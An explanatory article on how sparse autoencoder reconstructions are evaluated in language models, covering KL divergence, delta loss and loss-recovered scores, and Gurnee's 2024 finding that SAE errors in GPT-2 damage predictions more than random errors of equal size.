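# KL divergence in sparse autoencoder reconstructions: why close reconstructions can distort a language model's predictions

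## Sparse autoencoders and what happens when their output replaces an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to approximate the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. In a language model, researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, so that hundreds of unlabelled numbers become a short list of recognisable items. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) calls the method the de facto standard for this kind of decomposition. If a researcher replaces the original state with the approximation, the model's predictions change, and they can change a lot even when the approximation is close to the original.

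### Inside the language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, lay out the sequence of operations. An embedding step turns each token into a vector. A stack of blocks then processes the vectors, and each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP layer, which works on each position separately. Finally an unembedding step turns the last vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

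$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

An activation is any intermediate vector that the model computes. The most important one here is the residual stream. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector at its position instead of replacing it, so at any depth the residual stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models (768 in GPT-2 small) and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream does no processing itself and that all layers pass information to one another through it. Overwriting it at one depth therefore overwrites everything that the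 earlier layers have passed on.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate the weights that interact with it to match, without changing the model's outputs. Looking at a single coordinate is therefore unlikely to reveal much, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

### Why researchers look for sparse directions

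Some layers do have privileged coordinates, namely the neurons inside an MLP. These neurons were a natural place to start looking for interpretable units, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

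The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network represents each feature with one of these nearly perpendicular directions, an active feature will look a little like many others being slightly active. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

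Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two in overlapping directions, and a ReLU at the output, which sets negative numbers to zero, filtered out much of the interference. Bal ran a similar experiment with 32 features, eight dimensions and inputs that were zero 95% of the time. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important.

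In these toy networks, the experimenters chose the features themselves. Researchers hypothesize that the activations of real language models are also sparse sums of feature directions. This is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has known problems. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) lists some of them, including circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models that each need more than one dimension.

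Even if the hypothesis is roughly right, recovering the features means working out many unknown magnitudes from fewer known numbers, which has no unique answer in general. Sparsity narrows the choice, because very few of the endless ways to write an activation as a sum of directions use only a handful of them. Finding the sparsest answer exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard). Bricken and colleagues also didn't want a very powerful search because it might recover features that the language model itself cannot read from its own activations. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the model is.

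### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes $M$ numbers that are zero or positive, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder maps these back into the original space:

$$\text{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most entries at zero, and $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of the decoder matrix. Each $d_i$ is a direction in the same space as $x$, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of it goes into the reconstruction. If 50 of 30,000 entries are above zero on some token, the reconstruction is a fixed offset plus 50 scaled directions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré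 la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the activations at one place in the network, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \text{SAE}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

Training the SAE leaves the language model unchanged. The first term of the training loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $x - \text{SAE}(x)$. The second is a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse, weighted by $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, reducing the number of active entries typically makes the reconstruction worse. An SAE sparse enough to be readable will have some reconstruction error.

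The three main SAE designs differ in how they keep most entries at zero. Early SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the $f_i(x)$. This penalty grows with the size of each entry, so it pushes weakly useful entries to zero. The TopK design of Gao and colleagues has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each entry its own learned threshold, below which the entry counts as zero, and penalizes the number of active entries. The average of that number over tokens is called L0.

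The L1 penalty penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, so the active entries come out systematically too small, and so does the reconstruction. Researchers call this shrinkage. For example, for an activation of size $a$ along a single decoder direction of length one, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$. Its minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, but a perfect reconstruction needs $f = a$. Bal measured the effect in the toy network by freezing the choice of active entries and re-optimising only their sizes, which rose by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and hardly changed in the TopK SAE. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with a similar procedure on language-model activations, but correcting the sizes closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the ReLU and TopK designs, so shrinkage doesn't fully explain why some SAEs reconstruct poorly.

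### Latents and features

The literature uses the word "feature" for two different things, which causes much confusion. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an SAE feature as the activation of one of the SAE's hidden units. Other authors use the word for something inside the language model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a large public set of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, calls the learned directions "latents" to avoid this ambiguity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining a latent as a learned component of the SAE and a feature as a property of the model that latents may capture.

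In what follows, a latent is one entry of the SAE's dictionary, with its activation $f_i(x)$ and its decoder direction $d_i$. A feature is a variable that the language model itself represents and uses. Latents come into existence whenever somebody trains an SAE. To say that a latent matches a feature is to make a claim about the language model, and the claim can be false. (Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature, it should be said. Elhage and colleagues considered three for their toy models and declined to commit themselves firmly to any.)

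Researchers often pass over this step. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that latents "are commonly interpreted as features used by the model during its computation". This interpretation can be wrong in several known ways. One feature may be split across several latents. A latent for a general feature may not activate wherever a more specific latent does, because the specific latent also encodes the general feature.

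In the toy network where the true features are known, Bal found that an SAE's decoder can learn a feature's direction almost perfectly while its encoder fails to activate the latent when the feature is present. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Bal then tested each match by intervening on the latent. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched latents never became active when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 never did. We can't infer much from a network this small about how often this happens in GPT-2 or Gemma.

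### Patching the reconstruction into the model

Patching means replacing an activation during the model's forward pass and letting the rest of the computation run. With an SAE it goes like this:

1. Run the language model on a text in the ordinary way and record the next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text up to the layer where the SAE belongs, and take the activation $x$.
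3. Feed $x$ to the SAE and compute SAE($x$).
4. Write SAE($x$) into the model where $x$ was. Researchers usually do this at every position in the text, though they can also do it at a single one.
5. Let the remaining layers run with their weights unchanged, read off the new logits, apply softmax, and compare the new probabilities with the old.

The text and the weights are the same in both runs, so any change in the output comes from the reconstruction error. Researchers mostly measure this change with the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities differ from the old ones, or with the increase in the model's loss on the actual next token.

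The effect of patching in an SAE's output depends on where in the model the SAE is placed. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, on MLP outputs and on attention outputs. Squared error relative to the variance of the activations was roughly comparable at all three sites, but patching in the residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the model's loss more. This is not very surprising, because a patch to the residual stream replaces the accumulated output of every earlier layer, while the other two replace one layer's contribution. Still, it suggests that the size of the squared error does not by itself determine how much the loss rises.

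Some studies avoid the damage by adding the reconstruction error, $x$ − SAE($x$), back to the SAE's output as a constant. This restores the original activation exactly, and the model's output with it. Researchers can then switch off single latents and observe the effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this in Gemma 2 2B with one SAE after each of the 26 layers, 425,984 latents in total. This is a sensible way to study individual latents, but the model then runs partly on a vector that no latent explains. Patching without the error term shows how much the predictions depended on that vector.

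The training loss measures none of this. Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE trained only on activations could in theory learn latents that reflect structure in the text but are irrelevant to what the network does. They therefore used effects on the output as an independent check and found, for example, that switching off their Arabic-script latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly, without revealing any structure, by having a latent for every point in the space.

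Training penalizes the distance between $x$ and SAE($x$), but SAE users want to know whether the latents are the variables the model computes with. A small distance doesn't guarantee that, or even that the model's predictions will stay about the same when SAE($x$) replaces $x$. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors in GPT-2 changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size.

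## How the change in the model's predictions is measured

To compare two replacements, researchers measure how far each one moves the model's next-token probabilities. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, used two measures, the KL divergence and the rise in the model's loss. They have the same unit and are often close on ordinary text, but they measure slightly different things. Many papers also convert them into scores between 0 and 1, which are harder to interpret than they look.

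### KL divergence

Take one position in a text. Let $P$ be the original model's distribution over the next token, with probability $p_i$ for token $i$, and let $Q$ be the distribution after patching, with probabilities $q_i$. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its old probability to its new one, weighted by the old probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows without bound as the new probability $q_i$ approaches zero for any token to which the original model gave a nonzero probability. Researchers compute the sum at every position and average the results.

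Because the weights are the original probabilities, changes to tokens that are unlikely under $P$ add little to the KL divergence. Suppose the patch divides one token's probability by 100 and scales up all the others by the same factor, so that the total is still 1. The KL divergence is about 1.96 nats if the token started at 50%, and about 0.0004 nats if it started at 0.01%.

When the patch makes an unlikely token more probable, the KL divergence rises only because the other tokens lose probability. If the patch raises a token from 0.01% to 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.0095 nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.036 nats for the same change, nearly four times as much, because each token's log ratio is then weighted by its probability in the patched model, which is higher for this token. Putting $P$ first makes sense because researchers are trying to explain the original model.

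Papers differ in which distribution they put first in the KL divergence, so readers need to check the order before comparing figures from two papers. Gurnee puts the original distribution first, as do Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, puts the patched distribution first. Karvonen (2025) does the same in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, though this may only follow the PyTorch library, whose KL function takes the approximating distribution as its first argument.

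### Delta loss

A language model's loss on a text (its cross-entropy loss) is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. Delta loss is the amount by which this average rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. At a position where the true next token is $t$, the rise is

$$-\ln q_t - (-\ln p_t) = \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

This is the same log-ratio as in the KL divergence, but for one token instead of a weighted average over all of them. If the true next token were a random draw from $P$, token $i$ would come up with probability $p_i$, and the expected rise would be

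$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right] = \sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

So on text that the model itself has written, sampled from its unaltered probabilities, delta loss and KL divergence agree on average. Text written by people follows some other distribution $R$, and there the expected delta loss is

$$\sum_i r_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = D_{\text{KL}}(R\,\|\,Q) - D_{\text{KL}}(R\,\|\,P)$$

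The change in loss is how much further the patched model is from the text than the original model was. It is usually close to the KL divergence because pretraining pushes $P$ towards $R$. But patching can lower the loss, since a difference between two divergences can be negative, while the KL divergence itself cannot.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the measures coming apart. Let the original probabilities be $P = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ and the patched ones $Q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5)$, and let the first token be the one that actually comes next. Its probability is 0.4 in both cases, so the loss doesn't change at all. The KL divergence is

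$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.4} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0 + 0.805 - 0.161 = 0.644$$

The model's most probable token has become its least probable, but delta loss at this position is zero. The KL divergence is the same in both directions here only because $P$ and $Q$ have two values swapped. Gurnee prefers the KL divergence partly because of this kind of case, in which the correct token keeps its probability while all the top tokens change.

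Some of this evens out over many positions. If the next token in the example is drawn from $P$, delta loss is 0 in 40% of cases, +1.61 in 50% and −1.61 in 10%. The average is 0.644 nats, the same as the KL divergence, but the standard deviation is 1.07 nats. In effect, delta loss estimates the average from one random token per position, while the KL divergence uses the whole distribution and so needs far less text to give a stable average. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, plots delta loss against position in the text. The measurements were so noisy that they showed only signs that delta loss is slightly lower on the first few tokens.

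Delta loss was still their main measure, and Karvonen calls it the primary evaluation metric for SAEs. One argument for it is that it reflects only the changes that affect how well the model predicts real text, and researchers disagree about whether the other changes are worth explaining.

### Loss recovered and the KL score

Papers often report neither quantity directly. They report a score that compares the SAE with a much cruder intervention, usually zero ablation, which means overwriting the activation with a vector of zeros. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, use a score called loss recovered:

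$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_{\text{zero}}$ are the losses of the original, patched and ablated models. The numerator of the last fraction is delta loss. SAEBench also has a KL score, for which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the formula:

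$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{SAE}})}{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_{\text{zero}})}$$

On both scales a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs and their latents, publishes these figures for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. About 80 latents are active on an average token. The SAE explains 75% of the variance of the activations, so its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.25. The model's loss is 2.94 nats originally, 3.05 with the SAE patched in and 12.44 with zero ablation. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.10 nats for the SAE and 10.06 for zero ablation. The scores are

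$$\frac{12.44-3.05}{12.44-2.94} = \frac{9.39}{9.50} \approx 0.99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{0.10}{10.06}\approx 0.99$$

Delta loss is 0.11 nats and the KL divergence 0.10, so the two measures nearly agree, as one would expect on ordinary text.

The SAE scores 0.99 even though it raises the loss by 0.11 nats, which increases perplexity from about 18.9 to 21.1, or 12%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. The score is high mainly because zero ablation is so destructive that almost any SAE will look good by comparison. The ablated model's loss is 12.44 nats, and a model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would have a loss of 12.45.

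At this layer, an SAE could raise the loss by 0.95 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.6, and still score 0.90. Because of rounding, a score printed as 0.99 could mean a delta loss anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.14 nats, so one SAE may raise the loss three times as much as another with the same printed score.

Comparing scores across different places in a model is even less informative, because the damage from zero ablation varies so much between them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) includes some extreme cases from Gemma 7B, an earlier Google model, in its loss tables. Three of the paper's SAEs appear below with the one from Neuronpedia.

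| SAE | Original loss | Patched loss | Zero-ablated loss | Delta loss | Change in perplexity | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, layer 12 (Neuronpedia) | 2.94 | 3.05 | 12.44 | +0.11 | +12% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B, residual stream, layer 13 (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | 2.543 | 3.442 | 30.359 | +0.900 | +146% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 7B, attention output, layer 20 (same) | 2.543 | 2.552 | 2.573 | +0.009 | +0.9% | 69.0% |
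| Gemma 7B, attention output, layer 27 (same) | 2.543 | 2.397 | 3.082 | −0.146 | −14% | 127.0% |

Loss recovered ranks the layer 13 and layer 20 SAEs in the wrong order for damage to the model's predictions. The layer 13 SAE scores 96.8% even though it more than doubles the model's perplexity. The layer 20 SAE does almost no harm but scores only 69.0%, because erasing that attention layer's output raises the model's loss by only 0.03 nats.

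At layer 27, the patched model predicts the text better than the original model does. The researchers investigated and found that their text differed from Gemma's pretraining data, and that replacing the attention output with its mean could lower the loss on this text. *C$^{2}$R* describes the KL score as bounded between 0 and 1, but only the upper bound is guaranteed, because an SAE that does more damage than zero ablation has a negative score. Loss recovered, unlike the KL score, can go above 1, as the table shows.

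### Choices that change the result

**Zero or mean ablation.** For the baseline, Chaudhry and colleagues replace each activation with the batch mean instead of zeros. They argue that a zero vector is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so zero ablation exaggerates the importance of whatever it removes. The mean removes only what is specific to each token, so it typically raises the loss less, and the same SAE scores lower against it. If mean ablation at the Gemma 2 layer above gave a loss of 8 nats (an invented figure), the SAE would score 0.98 instead of 0.99.

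Using mean ablation as the baseline is an improvement, but it doesn't make scores comparable across a model. Lieberum and colleagues point out that mean-ablating the residual stream also does far more damage than mean-ablating a single layer's output. And at some sites, such as layer 27 of Gemma 7B, replacing activations with their mean lowers the loss, so the denominator of loss recovered is negative and the score is meaningless. Delta loss and KL divergence in nats need no baseline, which seems a good reason to report them alongside any other metric.

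Gurnee's main experiments patched every position of 128-token sequences. The prediction at each position was then affected by the error in its own activation and, through the later attention layers, by the errors at earlier positions. To separate these effects, Gurnee also patched position 32 alone and measured the KL divergence over the next 16 tokens. As expected, it was lower than with every position patched. Including the 31 positions before the patch would lower the average KL divergence, because information in these models flows only forwards and the divergence at those positions is exactly zero.

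An average KL divergence of 0.10 nats could come from 0.10 nats on every token, or from 5 nats on one token in 50 and zero on the rest. The difference matters to someone studying how a model handles one particular prompt. Gurnee therefore reports the 99.9th percentile along with the mean. Chaudhry and colleagues report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, none of which would reveal the one-in-50 case.

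Models use special tokens to mark the start and end of a text and to pad short texts to a standard length. Karvonen and colleagues leave these tokens out of all their evaluations because some SAEs, including those of Gemma Scope, were not trained on them. A token left out of the average can still have its activation patched. The start token often has an unusually large activation, and every later position can read from it, so a bad reconstruction there could spoil predictions throughout the text even if the start token itself is left out of the average. Papers should therefore state whether special tokens were left unpatched or only left out of the average.

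Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues used 128, and Lieberum and colleagues used 1,024. Short contexts give more weight to the first few tokens of a text, which are the easiest to reconstruct. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the squared error starts close to zero and climbs quickly over those tokens. They also found that delta loss was lowest on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, perhaps because the SAEs had trained mostly on English. The difference between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was negligible in their tests.

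Nearly all published figures come from patching one layer at a time. Some uses of SAEs, such as tracing a computation from layer to layer, require patching several layers at once. The second SAE then receives an activation that the first has already distorted, and may reconstruct it worse than it would the original. Because the layers in between are nonlinear, the separate delta losses don't simply add up, so the combined effect can only be measured by patching in all the SAEs together.

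### A reproducible procedure

1. Choose text similar to what the SAE trained on, in sequences no longer than its training contexts. SAEBench uses 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens, or 409,600 tokens in all.
2. Patch the SAE's output in at one layer as described earlier, at every position except the special tokens and without adding the reconstruction error back.
3. Store the log-probabilities of both runs for the whole vocabulary, not just for the true next token.
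4. As a check on the code, repeat the patched run with $x$ itself as the replacement. The KL divergence and delta loss should both be zero, up to rounding.
5. At every ordinary position, compute $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ with the original distribution first, and $\ln(p_t/q_t)$ for the token that actually comes next.
6. Report the mean of each in nats, the 99th or 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence, the original loss, and the SAE's L0 and FVU.
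7. For a normalised score, run the model once more with mean ablation at the same positions, and print the ablated loss and KL divergence next to the score so that readers can undo the division.

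## The 2024 finding that SAE errors do more damage than random errors

A KL divergence of 0.10 nats measures how far an SAE's reconstruction moved a model's predictions. Any change to an activation will change the output to some extent, so judging whether 0.10 nats is a lot requires a comparison with other errors of the same size. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 29 March 2024, Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random points at exactly the same distance from the original activation.

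### The model and its SAEs

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common test case in interpretability because it is small and many researchers have already studied it. Joseph Bloom had trained one SAE on the residual stream at each of its 12 layers, and released them with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Each SAE has about 25,000 latents, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty, and gave the penalty the same weight at every layer. The model's ordinary loss is about 3.3 nats. With the SAEs patched in at five of the layers, Bloom's figures are:

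| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Patched loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 94% | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92% | 71 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93% | 59 | 3.57 |

These reconstructions are much closer than those of the Gemma Scope SAE described earlier, which explained 75% of the variance. But the increase in loss doesn't track the squared error very well. The layer 3 SAE leaves 3% of the variance unexplained and the layer 9 SAE leaves 8%, yet the layer 3 SAE raises the loss slightly more. The cause could be the kind of errors the SAE makes, or layer 3 could be more sensitive to errors of any kind. Comparing the SAE's error with a random error at the same layer helps to separate these possibilities.

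### What Gurnee put in place of the activation

Gurnee ran the model on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128, and in the main experiments patched one layer at a time at every position. Let $\epsilon = \|\text{SAE}(x) - x\|$ be the length of the reconstruction error. The main control, random substitution, replaces $x$ with

$$x_\epsilon = x + \epsilon\,u$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one that is isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in every direction of activation space. The SAE's output and $x_\epsilon$ are the same distance from $x$, so they score the same on squared error. The KL gap is the amount by which the SAE's KL divergence exceeds that of random substitution.

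Two vectors at the same distance from $x$ can make different angles with it. Suppose an SAE's output were $0.9x$. The error would have a length of $0.1\|x\|$, but the output would point in the same direction as $x$. A random error of that length would almost certainly be close to perpendicular to $x$, since in 768 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. It would turn the vector by about six degrees. Gurnee added a control that matches the angle instead of the distance, using random vectors with the same cosine similarity to $x$ as the SAE's output. One version has the length of the original activation, and the other has the length of the reconstruction.

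The last two substitutions isolate the effect of length. One keeps the original direction and gives it the SAE's length. The other keeps the SAE's direction and restores the original length:

$$\frac{\|\text{SAE}(x)\|}{\|x\|}\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|x\|}{\|\text{SAE}(x)\|}\,\text{SAE}(x)$$

On the residual stream, the average KL divergences fell into three clusters.

| Replacement | What it tests | Average KL divergence |
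|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | The SAE as it is | High |
| SAE reconstruction at the original length | Whether correcting the length helps | Slightly higher still |
| Random point at the same distance | Whether the size of the error explains the damage | Much lower |
| Random vector at the same angle (two lengths) | Whether the angle explains the damage | About the same as for the random point |
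| Original activation at the SAE's length | Whether the change in length explains the damage | Almost zero |

Depending on the layer, the SAE's KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times that of random substitution. The SAE also raised the model's loss two to four times as much. Bloom's SAE at layer 6 raises the loss by about 0.14 nats, which increases perplexity by 15%. If the loss ratio there were 3 (an illustrative figure within Gurnee's range), a random error of the same size would increase perplexity by about 5%.

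### Shrinkage and the change in length

The damage must come from the direction of the reconstruction, although the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes was the obvious explanation. Shortening the original activation to the length of the SAE's reconstruction had almost no effect on the model's predictions. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream each time a layer reads from it, so making the whole vector 10% shorter hardly changes what the next layer receives.

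Restoring the original length made the damage slightly worse, which Gurnee attributes to a larger squared error. For a reconstruction whose direction has cosine similarity $c$ with $x$, the length that minimises the squared error is $c\,\|x\|$, which is less than $\|x\|$ unless the directions match exactly. So even an SAE without an L1 penalty should produce somewhat short vectors. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have no such penalty, are about 10% shorter than the originals.

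Gurnee concludes that shrinkage does not cause the gap. This is slightly too strong, because the control tests only uniform shrinkage, in which every latent loses the same proportion of its size. An L1 penalty tends to subtract the same amount from each active latent, so small ones lose proportionally more. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions should have sizes 10 and 2, and the penalty subtracts 1 from each, leaving 9 and 1. Rescaling the result to its original length gives about 10.1 and 1.1, so the second latent is still little more than half its proper size. Uneven shrinkage therefore changes the direction of the reconstruction, which neither length control would detect. It would be better to re-optimise the sizes of the active latents before patching, or to test a TopK SAE, which hardly shrinks its latents.

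### Attention SAEs

Gurnee repeated the basic comparison with SAEs that another group had trained on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. These were probably the SAEs from *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, which often recovered more than 80% of the loss. Their KL divergence was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of random substitution, so for at least one layer the SAE did slightly less damage than the random substitution. The change in length also accounted for more of the difference here, though this varied by layer.

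Gurnee had expected a smaller effect here because these SAEs replace only one layer's output. That would explain a smaller KL divergence, but it doesn't so easily explain a smaller ratio, since the random error also disturbs only one layer's output. Something about the residual stream, or about Bloom's SAEs in particular, seems to make the SAE's errors more damaging relative to random errors.

### Checking for outliers and accumulated errors

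Gurnee plotted the KL divergence of individual tokens for every layer. The whole distribution was shifted toward higher values for the SAE than for random substitution, so a few outliers don't explain the gap.

Errors might also accumulate across positions. Random errors at different positions are independent, but an SAE may make the same error at every position of a text, for example by missing a feature that is active throughout. If an attention layer averages over 32 positions, independent errors partly cancel, so their average is about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times shorter than a single error, while the average of identical errors is as long as each one. An SAE's errors could then look much more harmful than random errors even if each one, taken alone, did no more damage.

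When Gurnee patched only position 32, the SAE's KL divergence at that position, averaged over 16,000 texts, was still more than twice that of random substitution for every layer. The same was true at the next position, 33, except for layer 11. This exception may not mean much, because layer 11 is the last layer and an error introduced there can reach the next position through only one attention layer.

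Gurnee next compared individual reconstructions with many random substitutions instead of one. For each of several tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random substitutions at layer 6 and measured how many standard deviations the SAE's KL divergence was above or below their average. Many reconstructions had a KL divergence close to the random average, but many others were far worse than nearly all of the random substitutions.

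This is hard to reconcile with Gurnee's description of SAE reconstructions as consistently in a bad part of the sphere around the activation. The reconstructions are in a bad part on average, and the histograms show that a handful of extreme tokens don't account for that average. But a researcher who patches an SAE into the model on one prompt may see an unremarkable error or a very damaging one, and the 2.2 to 4.5 range doesn't predict which.

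### Where the gap is large

Gurnee looked for a pattern in the tokens with the largest gaps and mostly didn't find one. The gap depended somewhat on position in the text and had a small correlation with the number of active latents. It was also larger where the reconstruction had a lower cosine similarity to the original. Getting closer to the original activation still tends to reduce the damage, even though the SAE's error does more damage than a random error of the same size.

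The correlations were strongest between layers, so a token with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, even though each layer has its own SAE. Engels and colleagues later found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where small and larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same contexts badly. They measured squared error, not KL divergence, so this is only indirect support, but both results suggest that some text is hard for SAEs in general.

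Gurnee also listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap at layer 6, counting only tokens that occurred at least five times. Many of them look rare, but this is weak evidence that the model or the SAE handles unfamiliar words badly, because the correlation between a token's frequency and its gap was about zero. An average over five occurrences is very noisy, so rare tokens will crowd the top and bottom of such a list whether or not frequency matters. Even for the listed tokens, the gap varied a great deal between occurrences, which Gurnee took to mean that the failures depend on context more than on the token itself.

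### Gurnee's candidate explanations

Gurnee didn't claim to know the cause, and offered six hypotheses:

- Random substitution may be a bad baseline, because real activations are not isotropic and much of a random error may fall in directions that the model mostly ignores.
- The L1 penalty may lead the SAE to leave out features that are active very often, or that are active together in groups, when a noisy version of all the features would preserve the predictions better.
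- Some features may be nonlinear, and so difficult for an SAE to reconstruct.
- The SAEs may not have trained for long enough, in which case the gap should change with further training.
- The same training recipe may suit some layers better than others, since the number of features probably varies with depth.
- The gap may be a quirk of GPT-2.

In Bloom's table, the SAEs' L0 ranges from 12 to 71 across layers, although Gurnee writes that it is about the same at every layer. The SAEs do share the number of latents and the weight of the L1 penalty. The worry about the training recipe is still reasonable, because activations get longer with depth. The squared error grows with the square of their length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it. As Bloom notes, a fixed weight therefore encourages sparsity less in later layers. Bloom also found a bug in the code meant to revive latents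 that never activate, but judged the SAEs still quite good.

### Replications

Gurnee asked other researchers to try the comparison on their own models. Few have done so, and almost all of the follow-up work uses GPT-2 small.

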